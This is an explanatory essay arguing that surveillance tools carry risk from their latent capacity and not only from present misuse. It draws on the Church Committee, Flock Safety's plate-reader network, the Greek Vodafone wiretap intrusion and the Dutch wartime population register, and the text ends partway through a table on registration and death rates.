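# Why a surveillance tool can be dangerous even when its present use is benign

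## Why might a surveillance tool be dangerous before anyone misuses it?

A surveillance tool is any device, database or network that lets its operators watch people or keep records about them, including street cameras, wiretaps, population registers and face-recognition software. Public debate about these tools is mostly about how they are used now, such as whom the police are watching, whether they have a warrant and how often they make mistakes. Civil-liberties groups and several former intelligence officers, among others, also argue that a tool can be dangerous even while everyone who runs it behaves well, because it will still be there when other people take over.

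Suppose a city buys 200 cameras to find stolen cars. Each camera photographs the licence plate of every passing car, and software checks the number against a list of stolen vehicles. Because owners often report a theft late, the city keeps every reading, with its time and place, for a year. An ordinance allows the police to search the readings only for stolen cars, and the police obey it.

The police now use this system to find stolen cars, and their *authority*, meaning what the law permits them to do, covers only that use. The system's *latent capacity*, meaning what someone could do with it whether or not anyone does, is much broader. With the existing equipment and a different search, an officer could list every car that parked near a union meeting, a clinic or a mosque on a given night, or follow one journalist's car back through twelve months. The council could widen the ordinance in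 an evening, and the cameras and readings would still be there if it later narrowed the ordinance again.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The tool will outlast the people who first control it.
2. Some later controllers may be hostile: they may want it for repression, whether they win an election, seize power, invade or break into the system.
3. The tool would let them do harm that they could not otherwise do, or let them do it sooner.
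4. Once the tool is in place, removing it is hard.
5. So the tool's risk is greater than the harm of its present misuse, and may be large even when there is no present misuse at all.

Premises 1 to 4 are mostly empirical. Historians and political scientists can gather evidence on how long such systems last, how often democracies turn repressive, what a secret police can do without a given database, and how often governments dismantle what they have built. But "hostile" and "harm" involve value judgments, so two people who agree on every forecast may still disagree about whether a government that uses the cameras to find illegal immigrants is repressing anyone. The argument does not show that the city should do without its cameras, since that depends on how much a small chance of grave harm later should count against stolen cars recovered now. It also does not rely on the view of republican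 political theorists that living under such a power is already a wrong, which they call domination.

Most of the dispute is over premises 3 and 4. The harm that matters in premise 3 is the *added harm*, which is the harm hostile controllers do with the tool minus the harm they would have done without it. A dictator with money can buy 200 cameras, so inheriting the city's cameras saves only the months it would have taken to buy and install them. And if the council could reliably switch off and wipe the system in the week before a hostile mayor took office, the argument would mostly fail.

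### Where the idea comes from

Justice Robert Jackson made a famous early version of this argument about a legal principle, in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The majority upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for disobeying a wartime military order that removed people of Japanese ancestry from their homes. Jackson reasoned that a military order rarely outlasts the emergency, and the next commander may revoke it, but a ruling that reconciles the order with the Constitution lasts. The principle behind the ruling, he wrote, remains "like a loaded weapon" that any later official who can plausibly claim an urgent need may use. As an example, he cited the earlier *Hirabayashi* case, in which the justices had approved a curfew for the same group and had taken care to say that they were approving nothing more. The *Korematsu* majority relied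 on that decision to approve removal.

Jackson used the image of a weapon to describe a legal precedent, but surveillance critics apply it to the capacity for surveillance. The image fits that capacity imperfectly, because Jackson thought the precedent would outlast the physical measure. A successor can scrap a camera network, just as one could scrap the military order, and the network also needs a budget every year. Premises 1 and 4 therefore need evidence about tools, which Jackson did not offer.

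Senator Frank Church, who chaired a Senate committee investigating the US intelligence agencies, opened public hearings on 29 October 1975 on the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to the published record, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), he said the danger lay in the agency's ability to turn its technology "against domestic communications". Between 1967 and 1973, the NSA had already searched international messages for about 1,650 American names on a "watch list", including some opponents of the Vietnam War. Church's own name was on the list, according to the National Constitution Center's *looking back at the church committee*.

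Two other senators distinguished what the NSA did from what it was allowed to do and what it was able to do. Richard Schweiker asked the agency's director, General Lew Allen, to set aside its past conduct and its rules and say whether someone with bad intentions could use the apparatus to monitor conversations inside the United States. Allen supposed that it was technically possible, but added that it would clearly violate the agency's directives. Walter Mondale then got Allen to agree that the precise limit on whom the agency monitored was a matter of policy, not law. Allen assured him that abuse was impossible under "any combination of the present players". Mondale accepted this but said he worried about a future "President 'A'" who might use the agency against political dissent.

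Church warned more starkly elsewhere that the agency's technology could allow a future dictator to "impose total tyranny" (quoted in an article by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, Common Dreams, 2013).

The committee's vice-chairman, John Tower, thought it mattered more to learn who had ordered the names onto the list than to dwell on the machinery. He said an exhaustive investigation had found two major abuses in 23 years, and both had ended. Allen also testified that the watch list had helped to stop large drug shipments and a terrorist attack in an American city. Tower was right that the machinery did nothing without orders, but the capacity remained after the watch list ended. Allen had closed the list by asking the agencies that submitted names to confirm that their requests were lawful, and Allen's own agency went on intercepting messages.

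*Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the Church Committee's final report, supports premise 1. The NSA obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies between 1947 and 1975, under six presidents. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's let government agencies handle essentially political intelligence. The report is weaker support for premise 4. It documents programmes that grew, and says that collected information creates "strong pressures to use it against the target", but a programme's growth doesn't show that it is hard to remove.

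William Binney, a mathematician who had largely automated the NSA's worldwide eavesdropping, brought the word "turnkey", which describes a system that a buyer can run at once, into the debate. In a *Wired* interview that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quotes in EFF (2012), he held his thumb and forefinger close together and said that the United States was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state". His evidence was partly where the NSA had tapped the network. Binney said that the agency could have tapped cables where they come ashore, which would have limited it to international traffic, all that the law then allowed. Instead, he said, it chose inland switches, which also carry most domestic traffic. If that is right, the agency acquired capacity beyond its authority when it chose where to put the equipment. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, denied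 the charge, testifying to a House subcommittee that the agency had neither the authorization nor the equipment to collect such data within the United States. The foundation, which was suing over the programme, pointed to evidence of a monitoring centre in an AT&T building in San Francisco.

Edward Snowden, the contractor whom Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, identified as the source of that year's NSA leaks, took up the phrase in a filmed interview. In Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*, he describes policy as the only restraint on the system. He predicts that a new leader will win an election, cite some crisis and "flip the switch", and that the result will be "turnkey tyranny". This makes the second half of premise 3 explicit. Opponents have time to notice and resist when a government must first build its apparatus, but not when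 it inherits one. Snowden also says that the people will then be able to do nothing, which is a much stronger claim than the argument needs. His access to the NSA's systems could show him what they collected, but not how likely such a leader was.

### When law stops limiting capacity

Mondale's remedy in 1975 was clearer law. Steven Cash, a former CIA officer and Senate staffer, doubts that this is enough. In *Capabilities Not Authorities*, an essay for The Steady State, an organisation of former national security officials, he argues that Americans could once focus on legal authority because administrations of both parties treated legal limits as binding, and because the limits of technology were often the real constraint anyway. Cash thinks both conditions have gone. Agencies now have phone location data, face recognition, stores of licence-plate records and commercial data that they can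 buy without a warrant. The Trump administration, in his account, treated legal limits as suggestions. Where leaders do that, an agency is limited only by what it is able to do.

Cash adds that repression also requires people who can make arrests, which discussions of surveillance tend to miss. Cash calls the combination of the data and the armed units of Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection the functional equivalent of an interior ministry, of the kind that Russia or Iran uses for internal control. On this account, a database is more dangerous in a country that already has such a force.

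The essay leaves some of its claims unsupported. Cash writes that capability exceeds authority "by orders of magnitude" but offers no way to measure either, and names broad areas in which officials disregarded the law but no particular cases. The remedies also don't fit the problem well. Cash asks for oversight, transparency, restrictions on combining data, and a restored expectation that constitutional limits bind. Most of these are rules, and a government that ignores rules can ignore new ones. The restriction on combining data could still help if agencies obey it in good times, because a later government would then inherit less combined data.

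In a piece on whether the United States had become a surveillance society, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) distinguishes five stages. *Capacity* is what technology would allow a society to build, *infrastructure* is what it has built, and *activation* is using that infrastructure to collect, store and analyse information. *Enforcement* is using the results to make people obey laws and rules, and *authoritarian abuse* is using them to stifle dissent and keep power. The invented city has built its infrastructure, activated it, and enforces one law with it. Latent capacity, as defined earlier, is narrower than the ACLU's *capacity* because it covers what people could do with the cameras the city has and excludes cameras it might one day buy.

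A mobile network has to know roughly where each phone is in order to work, but the ACLU notes that an operator could design it to discard that information. A society can therefore have infrastructure capable of surveillance and stop short of activating it. The ACLU expects agencies to push, over time, to exploit any capabilities they at first leave unused. As a sign that this is happening, it cites a Reuters report that intelligence information was secretly reaching domestic criminal investigators. That is only one case, and the ACLU says that the United States is "no Soviet Union or East Germany".

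### Dual use, function creep and the stored past

A tool is *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends with little or no change. Data analysis is an extreme case. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the scholar Mark Andrejevic's observation that for a statistician the step from targeted marketing to tracking terrorists is "all but non-existent". The techniques that rate borrowers or identify customers about to change phone companies also pick out suspects, and would pick out dissidents just as readily.

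A tool is dual-use from the start, but it can also undergo *function creep*, the gradual spread of a tool or dataset to purposes other than the one for which people accepted it. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, in *The concept of function creep* (2021), defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does, one that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. Each extension looks like a little more of the same, but together they amount to a change of kind that nobody debated. If the city's police began to search for uninsured cars, then for unpaid fines, then for people who had missed a court date, no single step would seem to call for a new decision about the cameras. A writer for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, objects that this makes creep sound like an aberration, when repurposing is how algorithmic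 systems normally operate. Either way, creep is only one route to harm. Guarding against gradual drift would not stop Snowden's new leader, who changes the tool's purpose suddenly and deliberately.

Whoever takes over a surveillance database also gets records from the years before, which makes it more dangerous in one respect than a loaded gun, which can be used only from the day someone picks it up. Brookings' *Recording Everything*, a paper on authoritarian governments and the falling price of digital storage, calls such an archive a "surveillance time machine" because security services can use it to listen in on people in the months and years before they became targets. Snowden made the same point about the NSA, saying that once someone falls under suspicion, even through a wrong number, the agency can search every past friendship and decision.

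A dictator could buy new cameras, but they would not show who attended last year's meetings. People who know that a hostile government is watching can leave the car at home, but they cannot erase the records of journeys they made when they had no reason to hide them. How much a hostile mayor would gain from the invented city's system therefore depends heavily on how long the city keeps its readings. If the city deletes them after a day, the mayor inherits the cameras and one day of traffic records, whereas a year of readings would let the mayor look up who drove to the opposition's meetings before the election.

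## How do tools bought for one purpose come to serve another?

The invented city's cameras could end up tracking the opposition even if the council never voted for it. A surveillance tool can acquire a new purpose in at least seven ways:

1. New people take control of it, through an election, a coup or an invasion, as occupying forces did with population registers in the Second World War.
2. A new law or policy widens what its present controllers may do.
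3. Its controllers turn it on new targets without any change in the rules.
4. A software update adds functions.
5. Its owners share the data or merge it with other records.
6. An insider uses it for private ends.
7. An outsider breaks in.

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, runs a real and much larger version of the city's system. It rents plate-reading cameras to police forces, shops, malls and neighbourhood associations. The company advertises more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 20 billion scans a month, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Officers must type in a reason for each search, and the system logs it. Journalists and researchers have obtained many of these logs through public-records requests, so there is unusually detailed evidence of how police use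 the system.

### How one camera's reading reaches the whole country

*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (UW Center for Human Rights, 2025) explains how Flock's camera system works. A camera photographs each passing car, and software turns the picture into text describing the plate, make, colour and even a roof rack or bumper sticker. This text is stored in Flock's central database. Each customer's cameras form a "network", and the customer chooses who else may search it: nobody, particular agencies, or every agency within a certain distance, the state or the country.

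Police can open their Flock network to agencies nationwide by ticking one box in the settings. They have a strong reason to do so, because Flock lets an agency search nationwide only if it shares its own data in return. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined this program, called National Lookup, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon to the Federal Trade Commission.

Woodburn Police Department's *Flock Safety Cameras* (2026) reports that, over ten months, 4,734 agencies ran 3.3 million searches that included the network in Woodburn, Oregon, which had at most 23 cameras. Police in other states ran 99% of those searches. Nearly all the searches also covered many other places, and only 306 were limited to Woodburn. In September and October 2025, fewer than one in 200 searches found a matching car there. The total therefore greatly overstates how often outsiders learned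 something about Woodburn's drivers, but it does indicate how many people could have.

Cities often did not know how widely they were sharing their camera data. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes another California city where a statewide search feature had been on, unannounced, in 29 of 30 cameras since they were installed. More than 250 agencies ran about 600,000 unauthorised searches before the police chief shut the cameras down.

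The university's researchers found that the US Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 local agencies in Washington state during 2025. At least eight agencies in the state had switched on sharing with the Border Patrol, which the researchers call "front door" access. The Border Patrol searched the data of at least ten others that had not explicitly authorised it, which the researchers call "back door" access. State law bars local police from spending their resources on civil immigration enforcement.

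The researchers could not determine whether Flock had opened those ten networks to the Border Patrol or the local police had done so by ticking the national box. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that the company had federal contracts. But Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Flock admitted to running trial programmes with the Border Patrol's parent agency and with Homeland Security Investigations. Langley said the company had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock has since ended both trials.

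Limiting access to agencies within the state may not be enough to prevent immigration searches. The researchers found no Border Patrol or other immigration searches in the logs of three agencies, and suggest that these three had given access only to agencies within the state. But in the same data, the police in Renton and Prosser also listed no out-of-state partners, and the Border Patrol searched both departments' data, which counts against this explanation.

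### New controllers, new rules and new targets

In the search log of Danville, Illinois, officers from around the country gave "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as a reason under both President Biden and President Trump. But every search with "immigration" as the reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Some of that difference could be a change in what officers typed. ICE had no contract with Flock and relied on what the Washington researchers call "side door" searches, in which a local officer with a login looks up a car as a favour. EFF cites a count of more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police made either at federal request, as an informal favour, or with a possible immigration focus.

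The same police force ran Danville's cameras before and after the inauguration. In the invented city, a hostile mayor has to win office before controlling the system, whereas hostile use of a shared network requires only one willing agency among several thousand. This makes premise 2 of the argument, that some later controllers may be hostile, much easier to satisfy.

It is less clear how much this added to ICE's reach, because ICE and other federal agencies had also searched Washington state's licensing database thousands of times, leading to arrests. That database identifies a car's registered owner, while Flock's cameras record where the car has been and can alert an officer the next time it passes.

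A policy change led Florida's wildlife police to search Flock cameras on ICE's behalf. In August 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis enrolled nearly 800 officers of the Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission in a federal programme that gives local police some immigration powers. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that in January 2026 those officers ran 38 immigration searches that reached the cameras of a university in Indiana, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Jay Stanley of the ACLU doubted that many cities had considered this possibility when debating whether to buy the cameras.

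Police can also use data collected in one state to enforce the laws of another. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas, where almost all abortions are illegal, searched the network nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The police log in Prosser, Washington, a state that protects access to abortion, recorded the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

Rules on a tool's use can also narrow. New York State barred its police from cooperating with ICE, formally or informally, on civil immigration matters, effective 25 August 2026. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a privacy group, had found police in Nassau County and several towns running searches for ICE, in some cases for drivers suspected of no crime. But officers had entered vague reasons for some searches, and S.T.O.P. (2026) notes that the state can enforce the ban only for searches it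 can see.

Police have also found new targets without any change in the law. EFF found 26 agencies that had searched the network over noise complaints, and several that had apparently used it to vet job applicants. Between January 2025 and March 2026, school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches, more than half their total, to check whether pupils lived in the district. The district defends the practice, saying that its schools are in demand and that families lie about where they live.

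Buford fits Bert-Jaap Koops's definition of function creep well. Each search was routine and had the same form as a search for a stolen car, but together the searches turned a crime-fighting tool into a way to check where children live.

### How common are these searches?

EFF (2025) obtained records of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies, made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests. In June 2025 the sheriff's office in Spokane County, Washington, searched 95 networks for a "work van", "bus" or "box truck" and gave its reason as "no kings", the name of that month's marches against the Trump administration. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, logged at least 38 protest searches over the year. Three agencies searched dozens of times for activists from Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that practises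 civil disobedience.

Some of these searches were meant to protect the marchers. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 of them after a tip that someone intended to harm people at protests. EFF accepts that others may have concerned real crimes, although in most cases the officer did not name one.

Even 999 protest searches would be fewer than one in 12,000 of the total. The share of searches made for immigration enforcement is harder to find. Federal agencies made about 6,000 (0.18%) of the searches that reached Woodburn, but some of those were unrelated to immigration, and the figure excludes searches by local officers on ICE's behalf. According to Hansen-White (2025), Flock told Senator Wyden that credible allegations of abuse across the 6,000 communities using its cameras were statistically negligible in number.

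These shares are lower bounds because they count only searches for which an officer typed a revealing reason. About 20% of the searches EFF reviewed gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "suspect". The logs have since become less informative because Flock began masking sensitive fields in December 2025 to protect officers and active cases, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock share data with ICE or federal agencies*. Flock's point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the network exists mainly to watch dissenters. It is a weaker reply to the argument that the network is dangerous because of what it could be used for, since the protest searches are evidence that an officer can look for cars near a march as easily as for a stolen car.

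The company says its cameras have aided about a million police investigations and helped to find about 10,000 missing people, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "Aided" is vague, and Woodburn's review is more useful because it covers outcomes. Officers there used Flock in 354 of 1,910 investigations. They recorded whether it helped in only 115 of these, and it had helped in 81. The department credits the cameras with 16 arrests and the recovery of nine stolen cars, worth about $40,000 in all. One of the men arrested had driven over his ex-girlfriend and evaded the police for six months. After the city switched the cameras off, the police could not trace the suspect's car in a homicide. Reported crime in Woodburn fell by about a tenth in 2025, but the department says it does not know whether the cameras contributed.

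### Software updates

After a council approves a camera, its software can gain new functions, usually without another vote. Flock's software can reportedly flag cars that keep returning to an area, identify cars often seen together and list every car that has visited a chosen place. Woodburn's network lacked one function, "convoy search", which looks for accomplices' vehicles. That function works on plate readings, so the city could presumably have gained it without new cameras. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that police can now search Flock's cameras for keywords and people, in large part because of AI analysis of footage.

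Updates can also remove capacity. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, require officers to link every search to a case, and let customers refuse outside searches for particular offences, including immigration ones. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates against plate readers. He called the changes "window dressing" because officers would still decide for themselves whom to search for. The shorter storage period does reduce the data a hostile successor would inherit, but Flock made that change itself, under public pressure, and could lengthen the period again.

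### Merging records

A government can gain new surveillance capacity by joining records it already holds. In 2025, the US government began doing this for immigration enforcement, using information people had supplied to pay taxes or get health care and food aid.

Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, with exceptions that include some criminal investigations. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed that ICE could ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of immigrants under criminal investigation, including those investigated for staying after a deportation order. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them. In June 2025 federal health officials also gave Homeland Security records of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.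 Meanwhile, the Department of Agriculture demanded states' records of food-stamp applicants.

By the end of February 2026, the courts had ruled differently on each set of records. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly halted the transfers of tax records in November 2025, holding that they had broken the confidentiality law, but an appeals court hearing a separate challenge declined in February to block the agreement itself. Judge Vince Chhabria at first barred Homeland Security from using the Medicaid records of the states that had sued. In December 2025 he allowed officials to share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but kept the bar on the rest. Judge Maxine Chesney blocked the demand for food-stamp records in the states that challenged it. Where these rulings restrain the government, they limit only what it is allowed to do, and the tax agency still has the addresses.

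### Insiders and intruders

An officer can also use a surveillance tool for personal reasons, such as looking up a former partner. Rankin and Lauer cite a *Washington Post* count of nearly 50 cases in which prosecutors or police departments had accused officers of misusing the cameras or charged them with it, many of them for tracking partners, ex-partners or relatives. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted one officer on 100 felony charges, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

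Flock's logs helped to expose some of this. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the company's voluntary audit tool revealed misuse. But the ACLU of Maine argues that the number of people caught does not show whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5%. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told the Associated Press that anyone with police experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches", since an older FBI database had the same problem. That makes insider misuse the most predictable of the seven routes. It is also the least like the takeover that worries Snowden, because one officer stalking one person neither requires nor causes a change of government.

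Wyden's letter warned that Flock did not require police customers to use multi-factor authentication, so a password alone could be enough to get into an account. Because most police accounts could search nationwide, a hacker or foreign spy who got into one of them could follow cars across the country.

In 2004 and 2005 intruders used a function built for lawful wiretaps to tap about a hundred mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including one belonging to the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. The function, meant for tapping calls under a warrant, had arrived with a software upgrade to Vodafone's telephone exchanges, which Ericsson made. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff would have used to enter warrants and keep track of taps, so the function was not in use. The intruders planted code that switched it on, copied the calls to prepaid phones and hid what they had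 done. They were discovered in early 2005, after a change to their own code caused text messages to fail.

This is an unusually clear case of harm from a latent capability. Vodafone's staff were not using the wiretap function at all, and the harm occurred without any change of government or law.

A 1994 law requires American phone companies to build in a similar function so that they can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese state, broke into several of these companies. That November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that law enforcement had sought under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use that information to learn whom the United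 States was investigating. The agencies did not say that the hackers had listened in through the wiretap function itself, as the intruders in Greece had.

### Why the second step is cheaper than the first

Critics of surveillance often argue that a modest system will lead to a sweeping one, and their opponents object that this is a slippery-slope argument. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) examines when such arguments are right. He uses the term for any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will take decision B, which you oppose.

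Volokh illustrates one of his mechanisms, cost-lowering, with street cameras. Suppose that 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras whose tapes the police soon record over, and 60% want the full system, with face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose also that 30% of those who want cameras of either kind think they cost too much, and that changing the law takes 55% of the vote.

| Proposal | Who votes for it | Share | Result |
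|---|---|---|---|
| From no cameras straight to the full system | Those who want the full system and accept the cost | 42% | Fails |
| From no cameras to limited cameras | The same voters, plus those who want limited cameras and accept the cost | 56% | Passes |
| From limited cameras to the full system | Everyone who wants the full system, now that the cameras are paid for | 60% | Passes |

Voters would reject the full system in a single vote, but they approve it in two steps. The 18% who liked it but objected to the price support it once the cameras are up, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The voters who wanted limited cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, and they cannot undo it because only 40% would now vote to remove everything.

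Volokh made these figures up, and different figures would give a different result. If 30% want no cameras, 40% want limited ones and 30% want the full system, and both outer groups prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme, there is no slippery slope. The moderates can vote with one side to install the cameras and with the other to stop anything further. Volokh also suggests ways to make the second step harder, such as establishing a constitutional right that forbids it or buying cameras that don't work with face recognition.

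Flock's network fits the cost-lowering mechanism in one respect. Once a town has its cameras, sharing them nationwide costs nothing and gives the town access to everybody else's. But in Volokh's account, voters decide whether to take the second step, whereas councils seldom voted on whether to give the Border Patrol or Florida's wildlife police access, and some learned of it from a journalist.

Slippery-slope reasoning, which opposes a step A because it may lead to a worse outcome B, is a fallacy when it doesn't explain how A could bring about B, or when it treats a possible B as certain. It is also incomplete if it ignores what people lose by refusing A. Volokh argues that the risk depends on whether later voters, judges and legislators will draw a line between A and B, since they will be different people with different views. This is his answer to the common objection that a sensible person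 can always draw that line. He also concedes that A sometimes makes B less likely, and that society has to accept some risky first steps, such as allowing police searches, which it cannot do without altogether.

The reasons people accept for the first step also matter. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law article on slippery slopes, points out that public decisions usually need a justification, so one policy leads to another mainly when accepting the argument for the first leads people to accept an argument for the second. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, defended their plate-reader searches to check pupils' addresses by noting that a false statement on the school form may be a felony. If the accepted reason for plate readers is that they help solve crimes, it covers these searches too. A council that had accepted them only for violent crime and stolen cars would have had stronger grounds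 to object.

In *The concept of function creep*, Koops lists slippery-slope arguments among the concepts related to function creep, and notes that people use "function creep" as a criticism. A new use alone doesn't justify the label. Using the invented city's cameras to find a stolen motorcycle would be new, but nobody would call it function creep.

By these standards, the warning that local plate readers would end up serving immigration enforcement was sound, because the way this could happen was identifiable in advance and police went on to do it. The larger warning, that such a network will help a government crush its opponents, rests on the same mechanisms but is still a forecast. The logs contain scattered searches for protesters' cars but no sign of a coordinated campaign.

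### Can a city take the cameras down again?

Premise 4 of the argument holds that a tool, once in place, is hard to remove. Many American cities tested this in 2026 by ending or suspending their use of Flock's plate readers. TechSpot reported at the end of August that Secure Justice, an Oakland group that campaigns against surveillance, had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, about 165 of them in 2026 and 90 in August alone. The Institute for Justice (2026) started a database that month of plate-reader contracts that local governments have cancelled or not renewed since the beginning of 2025, and The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) put the total at more than 100. The counts differ partly because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and covers more years.

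The cancellations continued through the autumn. Alexandria, Virginia, switched its cameras off at the end of October, and its vice mayor said the city was not simply changing supplier, according to Belmore's *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract. Several members had changed sides around the time it emerged that a police officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) reports that Columbus, Ohio, announced in early December it would let its contract lapse on Christmas Day.

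Republicans have also moved to restrict license-plate readers. At the end of August Florida's transport department barred all of them from state highways, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock's cameras.

This is evidence against premise 4, at least as a general rule. Santa Cruz, California, ended its contract with Flock less than two years after signing it. In Volokh's model, voters keep the cameras because they have already paid for them. The model may fail here because Flock charges a subscription, so a customer can save money by leaving.

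Removal has still been slower and less complete than the votes suggest. Plymouth, Minnesota, voted on 22 September 2026 to cancel its contract with Flock, which owns the cameras. The next morning the police suspended their accounts and wrote to the company, but they heard nothing from its head office for more than a week. The police chief then had staff unplug the cameras (Feder, 2026, *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). A month after the vote, the cameras were still on their poles.

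A city can also change suppliers and keep the same kind of surveillance. Denver ended its contract with Flock and awarded one for plate readers to Axon, a rival, in March 2026, according to the trade site Breached.company (2026). Los Angeles announced in July that it would not renew its contract with Flock, mainly because of a dispute over who owned the data, but was still negotiating with the company in September.

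The national network has not shrunk either. Flock says that new city contracts outnumbered non-renewals by about ten to one in 2026. It advertised more than 80,000 cameras in autumn 2025 and more than 120,000 in August 2026. More than 5,000 communities use its products, so the 214 departures amount to about one customer in 25. A council that removes its own cameras cannot remove those in the next town, or those outside hardware stores that share their readings with the police.

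Timing matters more than the totals, because the argument is about whether people will remove a tool before a hostile government uses it. Most of these cities acted after reports of immigration searches or stalking. Santa Cruz council member Susie O'Hara told National Public Radio that a turning point came six days before the vote, when an ICE agent killed a woman in Minneapolis. These councils could act because the federal government did not control them, but no comparable body can withdraw from a national database. Cancelling also leaves the results of past searches with outside agencies, each of which decides how long to keep them.

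## What happened when population records fell into hostile hands?

The councils that cancelled their plate-reader contracts had a choice that people under occupation do not have. The best-known example is the Netherlands. When Germany invaded in May 1940, Dutch municipalities held a card on every resident. Over the next five years the Germans and their helpers killed about 73% of the Jews living there, a larger share than in any other occupied country in western Europe.

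### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities had registered their residents since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for each person. Residents had to report changes such as a new address or a marriage. The cards also recorded membership in a Jewish congregation. H. W. Methorst, who directed the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that the system would follow people "from cradle to grave", simplify municipal administration and help social research.

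In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a survey of how governments have used population data in human rights abuses, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) argue that the Dutch population registration system helped the Germans kill Jews and Roma. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who succeeded Methorst as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of both groups. Seltzer and Anderson write that these registers and the related identity cards played an important role in the arrests that preceded deportation. They compare the death rate of 73% among Jews in the Netherlands with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. They also report that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration.

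According to Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, a study of how much registration mattered, the German occupiers first planned to compile a central list of Jews from the pre-war municipal register cards, which they could have done without any cooperation from Jews. Lentz pointed out that the Nazi definition of a Jew depended mainly on a person's grandparents, but the cards showed only membership of a congregation, and that tracing everyone's descent through older records would take years. A popular version of this history, in which the Germans simply took the names from the register, leaves out this difficulty.

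In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone in the occupied Netherlands with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the local mayor, on a form with 20 questions. In all, 160,820 people did so, and the Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jews.

Very few people refused. Many assumed that officials could easily find the same facts in government files or the congregations' own records, and that neighbours and colleagues knew who was Jewish anyway. If this convinced them that there was little point in staying silent, the pre-war records helped the Germans before anyone had searched them.

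Once the forms were in, clerks marked each Jewish resident's existing card with a "J" and fixed a clip to the top to make it quick to find. Lentz's office checked the forms closely and sent comments to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them. In 1942 the Germans demanded new lists with exact addresses, which the municipalities could supply because they recorded every change of address. Most Jews then received a summons at the listed address or were at home when the police came for them.

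Registration also made it harder to escape deportation through marriage to a non-Jew. On the 1941 forms, 18,886 people appeared to have such a marriage. Lentz's office thought this number unreliable, and in September 1942 the Germans made everyone who claimed a mixed marriage declare it again. By the end of November, only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the registration and the count, thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

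### Did registration raise the death toll?

Tammes nonetheless found no significant effect of registration by itself. He tested two hypotheses: that registration was essential, so few Jews would have died where nobody registered them, and that it was a useful aid, so more would have died where registration was complete. He first compared 21 countries or areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it, sorting them by whether the authorities had registered Jews before deporting or killing them.

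| Registration of Jews | Lowest share killed | Highest share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, before deportation | 18% (Bulgaria) | 92% (Kavala, in northern Greece) |
| Partial, or only after killing had begun | 50% (Romania) | 95% (Latvia) |
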